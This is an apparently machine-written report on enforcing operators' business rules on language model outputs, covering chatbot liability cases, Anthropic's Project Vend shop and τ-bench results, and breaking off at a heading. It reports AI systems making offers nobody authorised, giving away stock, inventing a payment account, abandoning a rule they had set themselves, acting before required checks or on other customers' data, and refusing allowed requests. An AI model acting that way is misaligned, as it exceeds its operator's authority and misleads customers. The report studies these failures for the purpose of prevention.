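# Enforcing operator-specified business rules on language model outputs at generation time

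## Business rules, and how breaking one differs from getting a fact wrong

A language model is a program that continues text, and many companies now build products on language models, such as shop assistants, airline help desks and internal tools for paying invoices. The company that deploys the model in a product is its operator. Business rules are the operator's requirements for what the model may say or do in that deployment, such as how large a refund it may grant, whom it has to identify first, or which sentence must appear in every message. The rules apply only in that deployment, and an answer can be fluent, polite and entirely true and still break one.

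In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline whose instructions to its customer service assistant might include "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." If a passenger asks whether it is raining at the airport, the answer "Yes, heavily" may be correct but still breaks the rule. A new employee given the same instruction would probably guess that the airline does not want to sound as if it were forecasting delays, and would follow the instruction. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to do the same.

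### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input at any moment is everything so far: the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, then the conversation, then whatever part of the answer already exists. From this the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

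p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The model computes the scores by applying numbers fixed during training to the prompt and the text added so far.

Nothing in this loop looks anything up. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, points out that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of the process, and that it occurs, when it does, because accurate continuations were likely in the training data. Training gives even less support for following a particular shop's refund policy. Suppose a customer who paid by credit card wants the refund sent to PayPal, which the shop does not allow, and the model has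 written "I'll send the refund to your". To use invented figures, the probability of the next word might be 0.7 for "credit" and 0.3 for "PayPal". An instruction in the system prompt shifts these probabilities, perhaps to 0.99 and 0.01. That is a large improvement, but a shop with 10,000 such conversations would still send about a hundred forbidden answers.

### Why training does not supply the rules

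Most operators never publish their internal rules, so models can't learn them from their training text. Publishing them would not help much, because rules differ between operators. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents on two policies written for the test, one for a shop and one for an airline. At the shop, the refund for a returned item may go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. At the airline, the refund for a cancelled flight goes to the original payment method. A model that had learned the typical refund policy would be wrong at one of the two.

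Rules also change. *TRACE* (2026) describes a user who paid a consulting invoice on an assistant's instructions and then received an audit finding. A policy update in October had introduced a requirement for procurement sign-off and documents showing competitive bids on professional services invoices over $25,000, and the assistant had mentioned neither.

Training can teach a model a general habit of following operators, which is what Askell and Carlsmith aim at, but it can't teach a limit that a finance department will set next month. An operator could train its own copy of a model on its own rules, but it would have to retrain the model every time a rule changed, and the model would still have some probability of breaking the rules.

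### Five rules for one shop

A small online shop with an AI assistant will serve as the running example. It has five rules:

1. The number rule: no refund above $200 without a manager.
2. The order rule: confirm the customer's identity before opening an order.
3. The record rule: refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.
4. The wording rule: every refund message states the processing time.
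5. The promise rule: never offer an exception to policy, in any wording.

The order rule and the record rule closely follow the retail policy in Yao and colleagues' *τ-bench*. That policy requires the agent to find the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. The processing time, which is immediate for a gift card and five to seven business days otherwise, comes from the same policy. The $200 limit and the ban on exceptions are invented, though the ban is similar to a rule in the *τ-bench* airline policy that forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer complains and explicitly asks for it.

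The five rules are useful examples because checking each one requires different evidence. For the number rule, a program compares the amount with 200 and looks for a manager's approval. The order rule depends on sequence, so the same lookup is a breach in the first minute of a conversation and routine in the third. Checking the record rule requires access to the shop's database. The wording rule can be checked from the text of the message alone. Checking the promise rule requires interpreting what the message means, which is much harder because a message like "I'm sure we can work something out for you" contains no suspicious words.

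Real requests tend to involve several rules at once. Three of the five rules apply when a stranger asks for a $250 refund to a different card. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 30 organisations and gave nine models requests that each involved several policies. The models mishandled 33.1% of these requests.

### True or false, permitted or forbidden

A factual hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. A rule breach is an output or action that breaks a business rule, whether or not anything in it is false. An output can be true or false and, separately, allowed or forbidden, which gives four cases. In the table's examples, the water bottle for sale holds one litre.

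| | The shop's rules permit it | The shop's rules forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The bottle holds one litre." | "That order arrived on Tuesday", to someone who has not yet confirmed their identity (order rule) |
| **False** | "The bottle holds two litres." | "Our policy lets me waive the return deadline for loyal customers" (promise rule) |

The two-litre bottle counts as permitted only because none of the five rules requires accuracy. Many operators do require it. The retail policy in *τ-bench*, for example, prohibits the agent from making up information, and under such a rule every invention is also a breach. But a true statement can still break a different rule, so an accuracy rule would not catch the sentence about Tuesday's delivery.

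The table also leaves out a class of utterances that commit the company instead of describing anything. "I have approved your refund" and "we'll waive the fee this time" are of this kind. Checking them against the facts rather misses the point, since the customer will take them as making something the case. (A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds.)

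In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a simulated customer, Chen Silva, wanted to return a tablet and have the money refunded to a credit card. The agent read the order record, which showed payment by gift card, and then wrote that it would refund $989.70 to the customer's Mastercard. It had the price and the order right, but its offer broke the record rule, and in the five-rule shop it would also have broken the number rule.

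Some commitments also report a past act. If the assistant writes "I have approved your refund" and no refund request ever ran, the sentence is false, even if the rules allow the refund. The same sentence can be false and also break a rule, so an auditor has to check both whether it is true and whether the rules allow it.

### Measuring the two failures separately

*SALMONN-duo* (2026) evaluates factual errors and policy violations separately. It describes a voice agent that handles simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and can hand a turn to a larger model. A model judge audited the recorded conversations twice. One audit looked for invented facts and misreported tool results, including false claims that an action had succeeded, and its instructions excluded policy compliance. The other looked for breaches of the written policy. For that audit, the judge had to quote the exact sentence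 that the agent had violated and was told not to turn a factual error into a policy violation "by implication". A single clear failure anywhere in a conversation was enough to fail it.

OpenAI's GPT-realtime-1.5, the baseline, hallucinated in 55% of conversations and complied with policy in 68%. A version of SALMONN-duo that passed every turn to the larger model also complied in 68% but hallucinated in 78%, so systems with the same compliance rate can differ by 23 percentage points in hallucination. The rates are not independent, though. When the developers added training penalties for both failures, hallucination fell from 77% to 62% and compliance rose from 61% to 75%. Because they penalised both together, the result doesn't show how much a remedy for one would have helped with the other.

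Individual failures suggest that more information often would not stop an agent from breaking a business rule. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports on agents doing business tasks in company software. One agent, told to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage, decided that such boards must be in a fridge, searched a "fridge" location that did not exist, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. Checking the real stock list would have corrected that false belief. In another task, the policy required days off to be consecutive, but the agent drew up a fragmented holiday schedule anyway. In procurement tasks, agents retrieved the margin and lead-time rules correctly but then dropped them from their reasoning, so more information would not have helped.

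### What a fact-checker can and cannot catch

The usual remedy for factual errors is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to draw on. Cossio notes that the literature often cites retrieval as effective against such errors. A fact-checker can then compare the finished answer with the same documents. Both methods help with the error about the two-litre bottle, but neither catches or prevents the statement about delivery on Tuesday, because every document in the shop confirms it. Retrieval can also usefully add the text of the rule to the prompt, but the rule then shifts the probabilities of the model's output just as any other part of the prompt does.

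Fact-checking can even flag text that a business rule requires. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a legal advice chatbot that must give the number of India's National Consumer Helpline in every response. A checker that flags any phone number missing from the source documents would flag this one every time, so *HalluDetect* instructs its checker never to count the helpline notice as a hallucination. The shop's wording rule would need the same exemption whenever the retrieved pages didn't include the processing time.

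A rule checker needs the rules and the company's own records, but little world knowledge. In a test from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund on PayPal, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model tried to send it there. The condition that stops this requires the refund to go to the payment method on record for that order or to a gift card. If the model can't access those records, whether its output breaks a rule may depend on a fact it has never seen.

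### A disputed boundary

Many researchers would call all of this hallucination, a term whose definition has varied for years. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it as the opposite of faithfulness to a source and notes that the criteria differ by task. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) added a class called instruction inconsistency, illustrated by a request to translate a question into Spanish. Cossio includes the same class, with an example in which the model answers the question in English instead of translating it, but classifies a chatbot's wrong refund advice to an airline customer as an ethical violation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also counts text that conflicts with instructions as hallucination, and *HalluScan* (2026) makes "instruction hallucination" a separate category.

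Some papers classify a broken instruction as a hallucination even when the output says nothing false. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven types of hallucination, one of which covers output with the wrong format, length, subject or tone. A refund message that omitted the processing time would presumably belong there, even if every word were true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines the idea formally. If I(q) is the set of instructions in a query q, then a response that leaves any member of I(q) unsatisfied is a "faithfulness hallucination", whether or not it is factually correct. *DuIVRS-2* (2026), which describes an automated phone system for checking the details of businesses, applies the label to a question about parking that the system asked when it should have asked about opening hours, although a question asserts nothing and so can hardly be factually wrong.

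*HalluScan* and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* define the failure by the user's prompt and intent. But the customer who wanted the refund on PayPal was the user, and Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted, so by that definition its answer was obedient even though it broke the record rule. Counting the system prompt as part of the query can repair the definition, but then the operator's instructions conflict with the customer's, and someone has to decide whose have more authority.

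Some sources describe breaking a business rule as a factual error or a hallucination. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a rule checker that translates a company's policy into logic and tests answers against it. The launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), offers the checker for both policy compliance and hallucination detection. The manual, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, describes content that contradicts the policy rules as factually incorrect. A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) likewise counts conflicts with real business workflows as hallucination.

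This usage has some merit when the answer describes the policy. The worked example in AWS's *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks* is a leave policy, and the answer under test wrongly tells a part-time employee that part-timers qualify. The company's policy makes that statement false. The usage fits badly when the answer describes nothing, as when it waives a fee, or when it accurately describes a customer's order to a stranger.

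Other researchers define "hallucination" more narrowly. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) criticize the lack of an agreed definition and reserve the term for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, which they distinguish from factual error. Under their definition, a model that is given a document saying the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though the answer is correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) limits the label to claims that contradict the reference answer, contradict themselves or get a specific detail wrong, so a true statement about a customer's order could not qualify, regardless of who receives it.

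The most useful definition here comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), which requires anyone who uses the word to name a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. A hallucination is then a wrong belief about the reference world, while in a planning error the model has the facts right but acts badly. If the reference world is the shop's policy and records, "Our policy lets me waive the deadline" is a hallucination, and AWS's usage is right to that extent. Reading out an order before the identity check is a planning error, and so is offering the Mastercard refund when the model can see that the customer paid by gift card. An operator who buys a "hallucination detector" should find out which reference world it uses, because a detector built on the narrow definitions will pass every sentence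 that is true but forbidden.

### Four points at which a rule can be enforced

Between the customer's question and its effect there are four places to intervene.

The operator can write the rule in the prompt. This takes almost no effort and works for any rule that a person can put into words, including the promise rule. As the PayPal figures showed, it makes a breach less likely but does not rule it out.

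Software can also enforce a formal constraint through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of any token that would violate the constraint to zero before each token is chosen. The phone system in *DuIVRS-2* once produced "D" when it had to choose between options A, B and C. A constraint allowing only those three options would make this error impossible. The method requires a constraint that a program can test on unfinished output.

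A rule checker or a second model acting as judge can read the whole answer before the customer sees it, but the customer has to wait. AWS's checker, for instance, needs the complete response and cannot check text as it streams. It also reports its findings without blocking anything, so the operator's own software has to decide what to do next.

The last place to enforce a rule is before a tool call runs. A tool call is the structured request a model uses to issue a refund or change an order. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model writes Python code in advance to check each proposed change to the database. The code computes the facts the policy depends on and lists any violations. Ordinary business software already does some of this. The tools in *τ-bench* reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply the airline's baggage allowances itself.

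A check at this point controls only what the company's systems do, and only before they do it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a telecom policy that requires the agent to verify, after taking a payment, that the bill shows as paid. A check that runs before the payment cannot enforce this requirement. Such a check also cannot retract what the agent has already told the customer. In the Chen Silva case, the program that guarded the tool calls rejected the refund to the Mastercard, but the customer had already read the sentence offering it.

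## Chatbots that promised what the company did not allow

A customer may act on an unauthorised offer before anyone at the company notices it. Jake Moffatt did so in November 2022. Most discussion of who pays for a chatbot's mistakes now refers to the resulting decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal is an online body that resolves certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

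### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that someone who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the airline's site with the actual policy, which did not allow bereavement requests after the trip.

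Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and then one back for C$845.38, and applied for the refund on November 17. The airline refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The often-quoted description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase of this argument, not the airline's wording. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was as responsible for its answers as for any static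 page. The airline also argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust. Finally, the airline relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. It requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer, and a loss that follows from the reliance. So Rivers did not enforce the chatbot's offer as a contract. He awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, which he put at C$650.88, and with interest and fees the airline had to pay C$812.02. (The sums contain two slips of ten dollars, both in the airline's favour. On the decision's own figures the difference is C$670.88.)

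The chatbot's answer misdescribed the policy and invited a claim that the policy ruled out. Inviting such a claim would break the promise rule in the five-rule shop. The breach was easy to detect, because a fact-checker could have compared the answer with the page it linked to. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it is unknown whether anyone had given it the rule. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model and may have just displayed text that someone at the airline had got wrong.

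### Offers that nobody had authorised

A fact-checker has less to check when a chatbot makes an offer without describing a policy. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, drawing on reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes such an offer from June 2026. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used BMW X3 from the dealer BMW Toronto. When the car developed serious problems, he asked whether the dealer would buy it back. A text message from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offered $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. He asked for $28,500 to see what would happen. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable, that "the team" would consider it, and that they should "lock in" at 3:30 that day. A sales representative then phoned to withdraw the offer, because Quinn was a chatbot and the dealer would pay only $20,000.

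After CBC contacted the dealer, it agreed to honour the first offer, so it bore the cost of about $7,160. (The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* presumably converts the same gap into US dollars.)

The first offer rested on a factual mistake. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer. The rule was that the chatbot should only relay offers from human staff. Shadbolt said that the dealer had never programmed it to negotiate, but that does not establish whether its instructions ever limited it to relaying offers. If the loan balance reached the chatbot labelled as a human offer, the first message complied with the rule, judged by the chatbot's inputs. The reply about $28,500 broke the rule because it did more than relay an offer.

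Checking buy-back prices against the dealer's records would have helped here. Software could block any price that doesn't match an offer approved by a named employee. The dealer chose a blunter remedy and now lets only employees present such offers.

In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. According to Jalopnik, a user had tricked the chatbot into the deal, whereas Giacomelli used no tricks. The agreement broke the rule that a chatbot may not set prices, but it did not misdescribe the car. That rule is so obvious that an operator could easily forget to write it down. Jalopnik mentions neither such an instruction nor a completed sale. If there was no sale, the dealer lost nothing on the car.

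Negligent misrepresentation fits these cases poorly because it requires an untrue or misleading statement. A law journal post, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, turns instead to apparent authority, the doctrine that binds a business to an agent's deal when the customer could reasonably think the agent had the power to make it. Giacomelli could reasonably think so, since the price was plausible and the message appeared to come from an employee. Hardly anyone could think a chatbot had the power to sell a new Tahoe for a dollar. The post's own example falls between these two cases. A British business's chatbot invented an 80% discount, and a customer then placed an order worth over £8,000. The story comes from an anonymous Reddit post, which is weak evidence that it happened.

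### A model in charge of a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, whereas the dealers' chatbots could only talk. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to get the model to misbehave.

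In *Project Vend*, the software developer Willison quotes part of Claudius's system prompt. It includes an instruction to generate profits, a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and a limit on the size of its orders. The quoted part has no rule about discounts. A profit target is a poor substitute, because any single discount can look like good customer service and the target doesn't determine how many are too many.

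Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give out many discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, a factual hallucination that no pricing rule would cover.

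One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The model had written this rule itself and still did not follow it. The losses came out of the shop's own balance.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and let the model see the purchase cost of every item in the inventory. The company also added a second model, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In one message, Cash gave Claudius two explicit rules: all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval, and no price could have a margin under 50%.

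Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many, so over 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each costs the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs only part. The rule about margins applied to prices, so the generosity shifted to transactions it did not cover. The five-rule shop has the same gap, since its number rule covers refunds but not store credit.

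Cash, the chief executive, was a poor supervisor partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash.

It gives more credit to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic imposed this procedure through the prompt, so Claudius could still skip it. Other controls did not depend on the model following instructions. For instance, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to be involved in every purchase.

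Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It is hard to say how much the procedures contributed, because the models, tools and prompts all changed during the same period, and the staff had begun to tire of haggling.

Some of the remaining failures involved rules that nobody had thought to write. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. Customers also persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, in effect setting a wording rule that should have been up to the operator.

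### Who answers for what a chatbot says

*Moffatt* sets no binding precedent, because in common-law systems a decision binds courts lower in the same hierarchy, and a small-claims tribunal has none below it. The order bound Air Canada, and Moffatt could have enforced it through the Provincial Court, but another judge in British Columbia is free to decide differently. Jalopnik therefore overstates the decision's effect when it writes that "Canadian law agrees" with Giacomelli. Courts in other countries may find the decision persuasive, but they are not bound by it either. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts could well adopt its reasoning, but no reported case there has tested this.

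The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result on May 12, 2026, in a suit by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Aesthetify's website chatbot had said yes when asked whether the two doctors who manage the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In other answers, it gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that the website texts and FAQs behind it contained no false statement about the doctors' qualifications.

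The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. Its main evidence that the company controlled the chatbot was the fix the company made after the association complained. The company had added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), and a filter that removed the word from the output. The court reasoned that the fix was easy, so the company could have made it before launch, and that the company should have expected patients to ask about qualifications. The filter would over-block, however, by suppressing true statements about the doctors on Aesthetify's website who had been advertised as specialists and did hold the title.

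Aesthetify must stop making the claims and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It must also pay the association €260 for its warning letter and the costs of the case. The court did not decide whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions, which is closer to what happened to the Chevrolet dealer. The judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that another German court, in Munich, issued a temporary injunction against Google in 2026 over false claims in its AI search summaries.

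The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided the other way in a case about an explicit promise. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a user who asked an AI app about a university and got details of a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app promised to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration, that the developer had not authorised the app to speak on the company's behalf, and that the user had shown no actual harm. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG writes that neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

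The two outcomes are compatible because the Hangzhou app was answering a general question about a university its provider did not run, while Air Canada and Aesthetify had put chatbots on their own sites to answer questions about their own services. Liang expects Chinese courts to demand more of a provider that has more control over the system and earns more from it. A shop that deploys an assistant to handle its refunds would rank high on both, so relying on the Hangzhou ruling would be unwise.

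DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", though the defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. DLA Piper reads the Canadian and German decisions as coming close to strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care. But the test in *Moffatt* was reasonable care, and Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had built or checked its chatbot. An operator that could show which rules it had given its model, and what it had done to enforce them, would at least have a basis for arguing that it took reasonable care.

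## Rules written in the prompt: what the τ-bench customer service tests show

The simplest way to give a model a company's rules is to write them in the system prompt in ordinary language and rely on the model to follow them. For the five-rule shop, this might take ten minutes, and lowering the refund limit from $200 to $150 would mean editing one number.

### What training contributes

The method works at all because developers train models to follow instructions and to rank them by source. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the customer's messages, which outrank tool outputs. If the shop's prompt rules out PayPal refunds and a customer asks for one, the model should refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in prose the behaviour each company trains its models towards. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, the IBM researcher Nathalie Baracaldo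 (2026) writes that such training makes models more reliable but that no method yet makes them fully reliable.

Training instils only a general habit of following rules, so the model still has to get a company's own rules from the prompt. Yao and colleagues measured how much the policy helps by deleting it from the prompt. On the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the shop's rules are close to common sense and the model could mostly guess them. GPT-3.5's success rate on the airline tasks fell by about one percentage point, so it had made little use of the policy.

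### How the tests work

In each *τ-bench* task, the agent under test talks with a second language model that plays the customer, following an instruction the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, and return the bottle.

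The agent has tools to look up customers and orders and to change the database, and its system prompt contains the policy. The airline policy is the harder of the two. The number of free checked bags depends on membership tier and cabin, and a booking can use at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. According to the policy, the cancellation tool does not check whether a cancellation is allowed, so nothing stops a forbidden cancellation if the model misapplies the rules in its prompt.

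After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the single outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes permit. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. This is fast and objective, but it misses a lot. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent could process a return without getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires and still pass. In the five-rule shop, this scoring would catch a refund that was too large or went to the wrong card, but it would miss an order opened before the identity check, a failure to state the processing time, and a promise that the assistant never carried out.

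*τ²-bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), adds a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, so the agent has to talk them through a repair. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it could operate the phone directly.

Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. Barres and colleagues had people read a sample of the conversations, and these readers found that the simulated customer made mistakes in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones. The mistakes made the task impossible in 12% of the retail conversations and 13% of the airline ones. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra, the company that developed the tests, included corrections in *τ³-Bench*, released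 in March 2026.

### Pass^4

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

pass^4 = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

In practice, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and estimate

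pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that succeeds in seven of eight attempts at a task scores 35/70, or 50%, for pass^4. With only four attempts, a single failure reduces the score for that task to zero.

This strictness is reasonable because customers can try again. If the shop's assistant correctly refuses a forbidden refund 90% of the time, a customer who opens four separate chats has about a 34% chance of getting the refund.

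The 66% is also the lowest pass^4 possible with an average of 90%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but its pass^4 is 90%. Comparing the average with pass^4 therefore shows whether failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in particular ones.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In June 2026, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, ran three models on the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-bench*, with the policy in the prompt and no other enforcement. GPT 5.4 completed 46% of the tasks in all four attempts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%. (Adding a second model to check each database change raised all three scores.)

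GPT 5.4 failed at least one attempt on 54% of the airline tasks, but a failed attempt doesn't necessarily break the airline's policy. In 24 of the tasks the right response is to refuse, and GPT 5.4 got 18 of these right every time, while Sonnet 4.6 got 23. The other 26 require the agent to change a booking after steps such as looking up records or getting a clear yes from the customer. GPT 5.4 got only 5 of these right every time, and Sonnet 4.6 got 13. An agent can fail such a task by skipping a step, but also by choosing the wrong flight or refusing something the policy allows. Refusing an allowed request is over-blocking, which loses the company a sale or a satisfied customer but doesn't break the policy's limits.

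The banking test in the table below is part of *τ³-Bench*. The test's rules are spread over 698 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant rules before it can apply them.

| Date | Test | Model | Average per attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% | |
| June 2025 | Airline | GPT-4.1 | 56% | |
| March 2026 | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
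| May 2026 | Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| June 2026 | Airline | GPT 5.4 | | 46% |
| June 2026 | Airline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 48% |
| June 2026 | Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 72% |

The banking scores come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* and predate the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better. *τ-knowledge* also reports that leading models "routinely break 80%" per attempt on the older airline, retail and telecom tests. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, put GPT-5.1 first in its own *τ²-Bench: Airline* runs on November 20, 2026, at 80.0%. But OpenRouter runs the test to compare the companies hosting the models, so its ranking is a poor guide to which model is best.

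A typical banking task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be about 2%. The actual figure was ten times higher, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. An operator could use that pattern to decide which requests to send to staff.

### Which rules agents break

A database comparison can't show which rule an agent broke. In *AGENTEST*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the rules one at a time. Their software collected rules from the system prompts and tool descriptions of the three *τ²-bench* agents, and used a language model to infer others that such a business would expect. It split the rules into 551 cases, each with a situation, a request and the required behaviour. It then built a matching database and simulated customer for each case where it could.

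The agents ran on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Two of the researchers reviewed every conversation and confirmed breaches in 89 cases for DeepSeek and 121 for Qwen.

| What the agent did | Closest shop rule | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an invalid or unsourced value in a tool call | Record rule | 43 | 46 |
| Acted despite a condition or limit that forbade it | Number rule | 13 | 22 |
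| Acted before a required check or confirmation | Order rule | 12 | 25 |
| Acted on another customer's data | Order rule | 9 | 10 |
| Handed over to a human at the wrong time, or acted afterwards | None | 6 | 10 |
| Stated unsupported facts or left out required information | Wording rule | 6 | 8 |

These are counts of broken rules, not failure rates, so they partly reflect how many rules of each kind the policies contain. They also leave out the rule the agents broke most often, which is in all three system prompts and forbids the agent to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. DeepSeek broke this rule in 69.3% of the plain test conversations and Qwen in 32.2%, so Quan and colleagues excluded it to keep it from dominating the counts. It is one of the simplest rules in the prompt, and a few lines of ordinary software could enforce it.

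About 60% of the conversations with a rule breach left the final database indistinguishable from that of a compliant conversation. Conversely, the reviewers found a breach in only seven of the 28 DeepSeek agents' conversations that *τ²-bench* scored as failures. The benchmark's scores therefore measure reasonably well whether an agent gets the job done, but only roughly whether it follows the rules.

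### Why they break them

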